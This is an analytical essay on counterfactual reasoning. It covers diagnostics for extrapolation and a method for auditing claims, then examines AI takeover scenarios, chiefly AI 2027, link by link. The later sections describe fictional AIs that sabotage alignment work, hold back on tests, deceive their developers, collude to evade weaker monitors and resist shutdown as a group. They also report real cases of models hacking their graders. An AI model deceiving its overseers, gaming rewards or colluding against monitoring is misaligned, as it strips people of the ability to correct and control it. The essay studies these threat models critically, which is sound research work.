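King and Zeng tested one published study directly. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had analyzed 124 civil wars since the Second World War, and reported in 2000 that the odds of successful peacebuilding were 23 times higher with a large UN operation that included civilian tasks such as overseeing elections. Their data included only seven such operations. King and Zeng took each war and reversed the UN's decision about whether to intervene. None of the resulting cases was within the range of the data. One reason is that the warring parties had signed a treaty in all seven wars with such an operation, but in only about a fifth of the others.

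King and Zeng then added one term to the equation to let the effect of a UN operation vary with the length of the war. The two equations fitted the real wars almost equally well, but the original implied that the UN did the most good in the shortest wars, while the new one implied that it did hardly any good in them.

Sambanis and Doyle replied that they had never relied on this equation alone, and that it fitted the data better than the new one. King and Zeng, in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, answered that the 2000 study had examined five types of UN involvement and found an effect for only this one. They added that, by most measures, the original equation did not fit better than theirs. Sambanis and Doyle nevertheless accepted the general warning that any extrapolation depends on the model.

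In *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, Sambanis and Michaelides (2009) ran simulations with no risk of bias from extrapolation and found that King and Zeng's methods often gave a warning anyway, especially with few observations per variable. They concluded that the test is too severe for many data sets in political science. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) conceded that the test may be too cautious if the critics' assumptions hold, but replied that researchers usually cannot be certain that they do.

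A counterfactual can also be well supported even when it is far from any data. The political scientist James Morrow mentioned a friend who used the theory of relativity to work out what a car would look like if light traveled at 30 miles an hour. King and Zeng agree that theory can be a guide, but want researchers to admit when a conclusion depends on theory rather than historical evidence.

A counterfactual within the range of the data can still fail on cotenability. When King and Zeng turn Poland into an autocracy, they leave its legislature as effective as it was, although an autocrat would probably have weakened it. They discuss this problem as post-treatment bias, which occurs when a researcher holds fixed something that the supposed cause would have changed. In their example, a researcher studies how unemployment affects the survival of African dictatorships. If she holds fixed whether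 armed plotters are inside the palace gates five minutes before a coup, she will find almost no effect, even if unemployment brought the plotters there.

This problem may explain some of the low figures in the table. Few full democracies have a powerless legislature, so changing an autocracy into a democracy without changing its legislature can produce a combination that no real country has. King and Zeng suggest that variables such as democracy and national income, which tend to change together in reality, should be changed together. This brings the imagined cases closer to real ones, but the researcher no longer learns what democracy alone would have done.

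### Why these verdicts cannot be averaged

These critics applied different standards to different things, including single claims, chapters, whole fields and imagined countries. Even without these differences, an average would be misleading because critics do not choose their targets at random. A reviewer has more to say about a bad argument than a sound one, and a striking failure attracts many critics. Elster, Tetlock and Belkin, Lebow and Levy all discuss Fogel's motor vehicles, so adding up their examples would count the same mistake four times. Praise is selective too. Harvey's book, which won the top prize of Canada's political scientists, is unlikely to be typical.

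How often published counterfactuals meet the requirement also depends on how "counterfactual" is defined. *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein* quotes the historian Richard Evans's verdict that counterfactuals "aren't any real use at all" for understanding the past. Levy notes that Evans defines counterfactuals as changes that lead to different outcomes. An audit using this definition would exclude Harvey's study, because he concludes that the outcome would have been the same. According to Levy, many other serious applications of the method have reached similar conclusions.

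Critics can also mistake an unstated principle for a false one. Fearon says that the counterfactuals in political science are "often implicit and underdeveloped", and he quotes a typical one from Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations. Waltz claimed that even if nobody had ever split the atom, the United States and the Soviet Union would have been far stronger militarily than any other country. The quoted passage states no connecting principle, but a reader can easily supply the principle that military strength depends largely on a country's size and industry. This is much better supported than Ferguson's stated principle that a stronger Germany would have been more peaceful, yet an auditor who checked only whether principles were stated would accept Ferguson's argument and reject Waltz's.

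### How to conduct a sound audit

An auditor would choose articles at random from a defined list, such as every article on the causes of wars in ten journals over twenty years. Taking one claim from each article would prevent a few authors who make many counterfactual claims from dominating the results. The sample should include causal claims that do not contain the word "if", since many counterfactuals are implicit. The auditor would need about 100 claims to estimate the share that meet the requirement to within ten percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, and about 400 to estimate it to within five.

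Coders would then write out the antecedent, relevant conditions, connecting principle and consequent of each claim. They would need written rules for doubtful cases, such as whether to treat Ferguson's "might" as "would". They would also need to record what the author is comparing the real event with. *When to use counterfactuals in causal historiography* recommends making this explicit when a cause prevented some other event that readers could mistake for the proper comparison. For example, if an author writes that Franz Ferdinand's assassination caused the war, the coders should note whether she imagines that he survived or that another assassin killed him later.

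Coders should record separately whether the author states a connecting principle, whether the principle is defensible, and whether the conditions are cotenable with the antecedent. The table below shows how a coder might score four claims.

| Claim | Principle stated? | Principle defensible? | Conditions cotenable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger German army would have prevented war in 1914 (Ferguson) | Yes | No evidence given | Doubtful: France and Russia would probably have responded |
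| The two superpowers would have been strongest without nuclear weapons (Waltz) | No | Yes | Probably |
| Gore would have invaded Iraq (Harvey) | Yes | Disputed | Partly: public opinion is doubtful |
| Peacebuilding would have failed more often without large UN operations (Doyle and Sambanis) | Yes, as an equation | Not from these data alone | Doubtful if the parties signed treaties because they expected UN help |

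Coders also need a "cannot tell" option. Without one, they will have to score an author who says too little as if she were wrong.

At least two people should score each claim independently. The share of claims on which they agree can be misleading, because two coders who pass nearly everything will usually agree by chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each coder passes 80 percent of the claims and they agree on 76 percent. They would agree on 68 percent by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is therefore 0.08 / 0.32, or 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coding rules would need more work before the pass rate was reliable.

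The coders' own views of history are likely to influence their scores. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way when those claims undermined their preferred explanation of the past. Lebow describes a survey of international relations specialists in which those most committed to theory were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals and the most likely to argue that later events would have returned history to its course.

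An auditor could reduce this bias by hiding the author's name and conclusion from coders. A coder can judge whether France and Russia would have enlarged their armies in response to Germany without knowing that the author is arguing that Germany would have kept the peace. The auditor could also recruit coders from opposing schools of thought. War on the Rocks' *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?* describes a pilot study in which experts from different schools estimated how much supposed turning points in US-China relations had mattered. They agreed to a surprising extent that several had made little difference to China's present intentions and capabilities.

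Agreement between opposing schools is better evidence than agreement within one, because members of opposing schools are less likely to share a bias. Both schools may still be wrong if they rely on the same mistaken account of the period.

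## An AI takeover scenario with its connecting principles written out

In an AI takeover scenario, AI systems gain lasting control over human institutions against human wishes. The author supposes some change, such as AI systems that can do AI research by themselves, and argues that a takeover would follow. To get from that change to a takeover, she needs conditions and connecting principles, just as a historian does who supposes that Nixon won in 1960. But the change she supposes may happen, so her claim is a conditional forecast rather than a counterfactual.

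### When the story lies in the future

A forecaster can draw inferences from her antecedent that a historian cannot. Learning that Nixon had really won in 1960 would tell us something about how Castro survived, but a historian who only supposes that Nixon won cannot reason that way. Someone forecasting what will follow if AI systems take over AI research in 2027, however, can also assume that no government stopped it in time, because we would learn that too if it happened.

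She can do so only up to that date. Governments may no longer stand aside a year later, and automated research may itself be the reason. A forecaster therefore has to worry about cotenability mainly for conditions that come after the antecedent. An official deciding whether to halt a project is in the historian's position, because she wants to know what her decision would cause, not what it might reveal about current politics.

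The minimal-rewrite rule is hard to apply here because there is no record of 2028 to preserve. The closest substitute is to start from present trends and give a reason for each departure from them. The forecaster also has no certain facts about the period to hold fixed. China's distance behind American AI companies in October 2027 is another forecast, unlike Castro's rule in October 1962, which was a fact. However, events can prove her scenario wrong, which they can't do for a claim about a Nixon presidency that began in 1961.

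Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, taught counterfactual history as part of a course on forecasting. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, applied the Tetlock and Belkin criteria to the future, constructing three stories in which new technology pushes a crisis between nuclear powers into nuclear war. One begins with an AI-assisted cyberattack on command networks, another with a third party that disguises its attack, and the last with disinformation about a state's nuclear forces. Johnson wanted to make policymakers less confident in what he calls the "official future". His stories are about war between states, and no AI seizes power in them.

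Bareis, Ackerl and Heil's subject is closer. They reviewed 81 papers to find the tacit assumptions behind predictions of existential risk from AI. The analysis below applies the historians' criteria to a takeover scenario, which nobody appears to have done in published work.

### The story and its five links

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is the most suitable scenario. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story has two endings, and only the "race" ending leads to a takeover.

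In that branch, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI models to speed up its own research. China steals one of the models in February 2027 and so stays close behind. By September, a model called Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, but its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain intended. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times* in October. The public and Congress are outraged, but a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

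Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 becomes the government's most trusted adviser and makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart. Another AI replaces both of them and, in 2030, kills almost everyone.

The story can be divided into five links. This division is not in the original, which also leaves several of the principles below for the reader to supply.

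| Link | What the story supposes | What it holds fixed | Principle it needs | Do the authors state it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speeds itself up | AI does all the coding at the leading company by March 2027 | No disaster, supply failure or deliberate slowdown | Better AI speeds up research faster than further improvements get harder | Yes, with a numerical model |
| Training produces unintended goals | OpenBrain trains its models mostly to succeed at hard tasks | Alignment gets a small share of the effort | Training instills goals that score well, and these include gaining influence | Yes, along with rival hypotheses |
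| The systems act together and nobody stops them | 300,000 copies of Agent-4 do the company's research | China is two months behind, and weaker AIs do the monitoring | Copies of a model pursue common aims, and leaders in a race will not give up a useful system on ambiguous evidence | Partly, within the story |
| They gain decisive power | Agent-5 advises officials and later directs factories | One American company leads, and defensive AI stays too weak | Competing institutions hand decisions to the best adviser and cannot take them back | Partly, within the story |
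| Human opposition fails | Voters, Congress and allies object | Officials fear losing to China more than they fear the AI | Opponents act too slowly, or through people the AI already advises | Partly, within the story |

AI Futures Project published five supplements, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The security supplement helps to justify the scenario's assumption that theft keeps China close behind in AI. None of the supplements explains how the AI systems would act together, gain power or overcome opposition.

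Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, read part of a draft of *AI 2027*. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he calls it "undeniably vivid" and says its flourishes remind him of a thriller. Vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is, so a reader of *AI 2027* has good reason to look for the connecting principles it relies on.

### Research that speeds itself up

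This is the most fully worked-out link in the scenario. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from an AI that codes better and faster than any human and divides the remaining path to superintelligence into three stages. For each stage, it estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help and how many times faster the available AI would make the work.

| Stage | Humans alone (median) | Speedup from AI, start to end | Resulting time (median) |
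|---|---|---|---|
| From best coder to best AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| To an AI researcher far beyond any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| To superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

More than a century of human work thus shrinks to about a year. These estimates are extremely uncertain. The 80 percent interval for how long humans working alone would need to complete the last stage runs from 2.4 to a million years. The interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

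The speedups come largely from guesses. To get the figure of 25, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagined a company whose researchers all worked 30 times faster on the same computers. They informally polled six AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that they would work at 60 percent of their pace with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent for leading companies and extended it to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the computing power. Since 30 × 0.22 is about 7, they took 7 as the basic speedup. They multiplied it by 3 for extra workers and by 2.5 for better ones, then applied a discount because copies of one AI share blind spots, which gave 26. Another method, which multiplied a longer list of separate speedups, gave 417, but they set that figure aside because it felt too high.

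In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained a newer version of the model, in which two numbers determine whether progress accelerates. They concern software efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power. When efficiency rises tenfold, AI systems get better at choosing experiments, and this multiplies the company's research effort by 10ᴹ. But the company needs 10^β times as much accumulated research for each further tenfold gain. In the simplest case, this means that:

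time for a tenfold gain / time for the previous one = 10^(β − M)

If M is 1.2 and β is 1, each gain takes about 63 percent as long as the one before, and progress accelerates. If M is 1 and β is 1.2, each gain takes about 58 percent longer, and the supposed explosion fades. The principle therefore requires M to be greater than β. Lifland's team estimates β from past AI progress. It estimates M from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones, and from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields.

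Some evidence about M appeared in 2026. In its second-quarter update, AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. Anthropic's model Opus 5 did as well as human experts on tasks whose answers could be checked. Lifland raised both of the estimates from which he derives M. But the results do not cover tasks whose correct answers are hard to obtain, and he and Kokotajlo had pointed out in 2025 that many research-taste tasks are like this.

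The team also tried to extrapolate the speedup in coding alone. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2x and guessed that the excess over 1 was doubling every five months. He took 20x as the level at which a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months.

The starting figure is uncertain. The evaluation group METR measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported a speedup of 4 in an internal survey. With the same doubling time, starting at 1.04 gives 44 months and starting at 4 gives 13.

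The update also extrapolated from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have favored numbers that fit their existing views.

### The early chapters and the revisions

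*AI 2027* has done fairly well so far. Its authors estimate that real progress has gone at 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace, and they judge its chapter on coding automation in early 2026 to be accurate. The chapter on mid-2026 was inaccurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects into one, but the authors have seen no sign of this. Chinese models were about seven months behind the best American ones, close to the six months in the story. The largest numerical error was predicting that AI would matter more to the public, when the survey the authors had chosen to follow showed no increase.

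These results support the research link but are little evidence about the others. By its own account, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores up to the end of 2026. Similarly, if Nixon had won in 1960, correctly predicting his win would not have shown what he would do about Cuba.

Their dates have changed several times. At publication, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to surpass humans at all cognitive tasks, but their median estimates were later. Lifland moved his estimate later in AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* in May 2025 after feedback, and the team released a new model that December. Peter Johnson and a blogger who writes as titotal had both pointed out problems in the old model. Critics especially disagreed with the assumption that the length of tasks AI can complete might grow faster than exponentially,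 which can change the predicted date by years. Lifland told AXRP that some of titotal's objections were right and had led to corrections, but that titotal was too dismissive of this kind of modeling.

Kokotajlo's median for AI that at least equals top experts at nearly every cognitive task moved from 2028 to 2030. Lifland's was 2035 when he gave the interview, and the team's estimates have since moved slightly earlier. The chain doesn't depend on the year 2027, so a delay alone doesn't weaken it. A slower takeoff could, because several later links rely on speed. The 2026 model gives very fast takeoffs a lower probability because it now accounts for the training a company must do before it can benefit from a software improvement.

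### Goals nobody intended

*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) describes six kinds of goal that Agent-3, the predecessor of Agent-4, might acquire. It might follow the company's written rules, what the developers wanted, or a distorted version of either. It might seek reward, meaning the score that training gives its actions. It might also pursue proxies, things that accompanied high scores during training, such as knowledge, resources and power, which are useful for almost any purpose. The last category covers all other goals, such as those based on ideas absorbed from science fiction.

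Kokotajlo illustrates proxies with an experiment on a small neural network. Researchers trained it to find cheese in a maze and always placed the cheese somewhere in the top right. When they later put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it on the way to the top right. "Find the cheese" and "go to the top right" had led to much the same behavior in training, so both earned similar scores.

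For each kind of goal, three of the authors gave a probability that it would play a prominent part. Several kinds can be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| Distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
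| Proxies, including power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other | 50% | 90% | 50% |

People who wrote the same story thus differ by a factor of ten on whether reward will matter. Lifland recalled that the team gave the story's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. He also said they had no forecast for alignment comparable to the one for takeoff, and that he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well.

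The link does not depend on those particular goals, because many others would also lead an AI to seek power. But some unintended goals would not lead it to do so. For example, an AI that unintentionally learned to please its users by exaggerating its results may have no reason to seek control of a government.

Some real models have pursued the score instead of the task. AI Futures Project cites a training run at OpenAI in which models hacked the grading system to get higher scores. Researchers caught them partly because the models wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. In an experiment at Anthropic, a model took biased actions it expected training to reinforce, although training did not reinforce them.

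These cases support the story only indirectly, because Agent-4 pursues proxies rather than reward. Kokotajlo distinguishes an AI that wants to receive reward from one that does whatever would earn a high score if it were still in training. The first might try to take over the grading system, while the second might carry on with its tasks.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three co-authors rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, covered its full range and would generalize to real use. They judged six of the properties "weakly plausible", including reward hacking (gaming the score) and learning the wrong goal from training. The label means that the evidence points toward the property but has serious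 weaknesses, and it is not a probability estimate. For example, the two studies of reward hacking found that models could progress from simple gaming to tampering with the reward itself, but seldom did. No study rated well on generalizing to real use. The studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so the ratings are limited evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Copies that act together

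Agent-4 never tries to escape from OpenBrain. Lifland explained to AXRP that an escaped AI would find few chips to run on and might unite people against it, while one that stays can design the company's next model and then gain influence over the government. Agent-4 therefore doesn't need to be able to copy itself onto other computers, so it matters less that Uuk and colleagues found the evidence for this ability contradictory and called it "speculative". Agent-4 does need to deceive its developers, which they rated weakly plausible based on seven assessments, and to understand its own situation, which they rated weakly implausible.

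The story also depends on the copies of Agent-4 working toward a common aim. AI 2027 supposes that no single copy minds being shut down, since this happens all the time in ordinary research, but that the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence, as human organizations do, because this helps it achieve its other goals. OpenBrain also trains the copies in huge teams on long and difficult tasks, which gives them practice at cooperating.

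But human organizations also contain people who report wrongdoing, like the employee who leaks the memo. The plan stays hidden only if none of the 300,000 copies does the same. This is more plausible for copies of one model, which share whatever goals training gave them, than for 300,000 people, but it is still an assumption.

In the story, OpenBrain's monitoring works to some extent. Agent-3 discovers that Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to its workings, as though some of its ability had been going into holding back. Other tests show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover. The failure is in the human decision, which depends on the institutional principle that leaders in a race will keep using a valuable system as long as the evidence against it is inconclusive.

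AI 2027 treats this decision as close. A single changed vote would have produced a tie, and in the scenario's other ending the committee chooses to slow down. By Levy's test for a good antecedent, the slowdown is therefore a very small departure from the race. The committee's fear of losing the lead depends on China being only two months behind, which depends on the theft in February. If the theft had failed, the case for a pause would have been much stronger.

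Agent-4 must then make Agent-5 loyal to itself, although OpenBrain's researchers could not make Agent-4 loyal to them. An author who says that alignment is too hard for the humans must explain why the AI can do it. Lifland accepted that the two difficulties are related. His main answer was that Agent-4 puts at least a thousand times as much high-quality thought into the problem as the humans did. He added that an AI may find it easier to pass on its existing goals than humans do to instill different ones. This makes the two claims consistent, but it relies on the research link having already produced hundreds of thousands of superhuman researchers.

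### From useful advice to power

Agent-5 gains power by being useful. Officials who consult it make better decisions than those who do not, so officials consult it more, and both countries let AI run their weapons programs because each fears the other. The connecting principle is that competition makes institutions delegate. This is a familiar idea, but the story also requires that institutions cannot regain control of the decisions they delegate.

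AI 2027 says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the scenario does not rely on an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Persuasion is another of the properties that Uuk and colleagues rated weakly plausible, on limited evidence.

Agent-5 works quietly, slanting its advice over months and arranging favors between politicians. Steering officials who consult it for hours every day differs from persuading someone in one conversation. Even strong evidence that AI can persuade people would therefore not show that slanted advice adds up to control.

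In the scenario, the AIs gain physical power through factories. In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs direct people to build robot factories in special zones, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. The scenario supports this growth with comparisons, such as a modern car factory, which makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory does not make its own steel or machine tools, as an economy that reproduced itself would have to.

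The story also assumes that one American company is clearly ahead. Lifland said this reflected OpenAI's apparent lead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that a close race now looks more likely. A close race would make it harder for one company's AI to control the government, but could also lead companies to take more risks. He suspects the government might still pick a favorite, whose rivals would then fall behind.

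A critic who rejects only the killings in 2030 has not refuted the takeover, because AI 2027 places the point of no return at the end of 2027, when humans are still alive and mostly content. Lifland thinks it less than 50 percent likely that an AI with unintended goals would kill everyone.

### Whether governments would stay passive

In *AI 2027*, the White House wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, authorizes cyberattacks on its Chinese rival and puts officials on the company's oversight committee, but it never stops the project.

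The forecasts behind the story assume this. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* lists "no government or self-imposed slowdown" among its assumptions. In 2026 AI Futures Project acknowledged that its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the authors had assumed there would be none. It now states explicitly that its dates assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

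This is a reasonable way to ask how fast AI could advance, but it is not enough for predicting a takeover, because the earlier links affect what governments do. If companies deploy many systems with unintended goals, some of those systems will probably cause incidents, and some incidents will become public, giving governments a reason to act. Government passivity in 2027 is therefore like Castro's rule in October 1962, since it comes after the antecedent, which could change it.

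Real incidents became public more than a year before the fictional leak of October 2027. During 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of agents getting around restrictions. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over inadequate safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which is law, that would each let the government block dangerous models.

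Complete government passivity is thus not cotenable with a series of public incidents, at least in the United States. But the story requires only that governments act too late, which is easier to defend. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, one of the three proposals, would take 18 months to start. In the story, about two months pass between the leak and the last point at which humans could have regained control.

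Whether 18 months is too long depends on the speed of the takeoff. Lifland's median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives roughly a one in five chance that it will take more than ten. Congress could pass several laws in ten years. An author who multiplies probabilities along the chain therefore has to estimate separately, for fast and slow takeoffs, how likely governments are to act too late.

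AI 2027 explains the failure of opposition by American officials' fear of China. In October 2027 the committee keeps going because China is only two months behind and might take the lead. In November China is three months behind and offers large concessions for a treaty, and the President refuses because America is winning. Each decision is believable by itself. But if officials race both when the lead is small and when it grows, the size of the lead explains little, and the scenario would need some other reason why no bargain ever appeals to them.

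Public opinion gives mixed evidence about opposition. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view. Yet the survey used for the scenario shows no rise in how much the public cares about AI compared with other issues, and politicians can more easily ignore a view that does not decide votes.

### Whether the defenders would stand still

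The takeover can succeed only if the AI systems that might expose Agent-4 and Agent-5 remain too weak to do so. By November 2027, OpenBrain's monitors are two obsolete models and Agent-4, which is colluding with its successor, Agent-5. Other American companies start three to nine months behind and play almost no part after the summer.

The research link makes it unlikely that the defenders would stay at their present level, so defensive AI that never improves is not cotenable with AI research that speeds itself up. The techniques that improve Agent-4 also reach other companies, and in the story these companies release models in July 2027 that nearly match OpenBrain's automated coder from January. Developers also improve their defenses when they learn of weaknesses. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, October 2026) reports that the company now monitors every reinforcement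 learning run of its most capable models, after outside testers found gaps.

The defenders might still fall further behind even as they improve. Agent-4 makes algorithmic progress 50 times faster, so a rival two months behind OpenBrain lags by 100 months of ordinary progress, or about eight years. When Agent-2 arrives at the beginning of 2027, progress is only three times faster, and the same two months amount to half a year. We therefore need to know how fast the takeoff is to judge whether a rival's AI could detect Agent-4.

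The rival's AI must also be willing to report what it finds. If ordinary training gives OpenBrain's models unintended goals, similar training will probably do the same to its competitors' models. This helps the takeover only if the AIs cooperate. Lifland thought they probably could but was unsure, because that depends on how similar their goals are.

In the story, the Chinese AI is the only one that understands what Agent-5 is doing, and the two make a deal. AI 2027 explains in some detail how they could enforce the deal, by jointly designing a successor and moving both countries' computers over to it. It says much less about why the Chinese AI, the weaker of the two, would not do better by informing on Agent-5. If several companies had systems of nearly equal ability, there would be more possible informers, and Agent-5 would have to reach an agreement with each of them or hide its plans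 from all of them.

One could test these conditions by changing them and rewriting the story. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends a similar test for policy proposals, which is to try writing a plausible story in which they succeed. The team thinks proposals often fail this test. Steven Veld, a researcher who worked with the team, has written a takeover story with several competing AIs. Lifland told AXRP that other people had also submitted alternatives, but that these were less exciting than the team had hoped.

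## Takeover arguments without a sequence of steps, and sceptical forecasts

Some people who expect an AI takeover would not defend *AI 2027* step by step, because they think the outcome is much easier to predict than the path to it. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), a co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a conflict between people and a superintelligence to a chess game between a person and a modern program. They include a story about how the disaster might happen, but only as an example, according to *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their main claim is that if anyone builds superhuman AI, humans will by default lose control of it, which the summary describes as the "one easy call" we can make about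 the future.

### The chess argument

Yudkowsky had used chess this way in an earlier essay, *Belief in Intelligence*. He did not know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would make against an ordinary grandmaster, but he could still predict that Kasparov would win.

This reply does not avoid the demand for a connecting principle. It offers a single principle, that the much more skilled side wins, in place of several. In chess the principle is lawlike, because ratings calculated from past games predict the results of games that nobody has played yet. If a player's opponent is rated D points higher, the player's expected score per game is:

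expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The champion Magnus Carlsen is rated 2853 and the program Stockfish an estimated 3549, so the rating difference D is 696. Carlsen's expected score is therefore about 0.018 per game, or roughly two points from a hundred games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, but nobody doubts that Stockfish would win the match.

Chess also holds many conditions fixed. The players start with equal armies, and neither can change the rules or switch the other off. Both are also trying to win, and a reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that we need to know this about Kasparov before we can predict the result. So even if the principle holds everywhere, it replaces only the later steps of a takeover scenario, in which AI systems gain power and overcome opposition. Anyone making the argument still has to show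 that training would give those systems goals that conflict with ours.

The principle could also become true by definition. If "more intelligent" just means "better at getting its way in the world", then the more intelligent side gets its way. But then an AI's results in mathematics or programming don't show that it is more intelligent in this sense, and the prediction about takeover depends on a fact that nobody has established.

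Resources can make up for a lack of skill even in chess. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal explains that a game between unequal players is usually made fair by having the stronger one start without some pieces. In a conflict with AI, humans would start with nearly all the pieces, including the power stations and the armies. There are also positions that nobody can win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example in which White has extra pieces that are useless. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White, though a person can see that it is a draw.

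Skill counts for less when luck matters and there is only one contest. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* compared the struggle for control to forecasting the weather a year ahead, where being much smarter than a meteorologist would hardly help. A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each game has about an 84 percent chance of winning the majority of 101 games, and about a 99.9 percent chance of winning the majority of 1,001. An AI that makes thousands of small moves whose effects add up would have the same kind of advantage as the better player in a long match. An AI that has to risk everything on a single attempt would not, although it might be able to wait until the odds were good.

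The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022) gives an example of a contest outside games in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He notes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. This is evidence that a large enough difference in ability can determine who has power. But it is only one case, and chimpanzees did not build humans, test them, or decide which ones to keep, as developers do with AI systems.

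To extend the chess principle, researchers would need contests in which the weaker side has more resources and can inspect its opponent or shut it down. They could start with computer security exercises, or with simulated companies in which an AI tries to gain control of the budget. They could vary the AI's skill and the defenders' resources separately, then check whether the results predicted the outcomes of new contests. If each increase in skill made up for a larger handicap, the principle would begin to look lawlike outside games. If the benefit of extra skill leveled off, victories at chess would be weak evidence about takeover.

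*AI could defeat all of us combined* relies on a different principle. It argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still win if they quickly came to rival human civilization in numbers and resources. Armies with more soldiers and supplies often win, so this principle has more historical support than the one from chess. But applying it requires explaining how the AI systems would get the resources, and that explanation will need a sequence of steps.

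### Many routes to the same end

Soares replies differently in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent, and says that most possible futures include it, while safety requires a narrow course. If so, a critic who finds a flaw in one story has ruled out only one of many ways to reach ruin.

The strength of this reply depends on how different the routes are. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route in which no AI hides its goals or plots against anyone. It starts from the observation that economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems cannot run without human work. Consumers do about 70 percent of the spending in the American economy, and about 60 percent of national income goes to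 labor. People can reliably buy coffee mainly because somebody needs their work and pays them for it.

If AI systems do that work more cheaply, most people lose both their wages and their influence over what the economy produces. Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that taxes AI companies and uses automated police depends much less on its citizens' cooperation.

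Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the government share out the wealth would move the problem elsewhere, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies would also use their growing wealth to push laws and public opinion toward more automation. A firm or country that kept humans in charge would fall behind its competitors. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide nothing important. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

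We can test some of the principles here on real cases. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the claim that governments listen to people whose money they need. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so the principle may hold only where democratic institutions are already weak.

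This route differs from the one in *AI 2027*, but the two also have a good deal in common.

| Assumption | *AI 2027* | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all the work that people do | Needed | Needed |
| Competition makes institutions hand decisions to AI | Needed | Needed |
| People cannot take those decisions back | Needed | Needed |
| AI systems secretly seek power | Needed | Not needed |
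| AI becomes superhuman within a year or two | Needed | Not needed |

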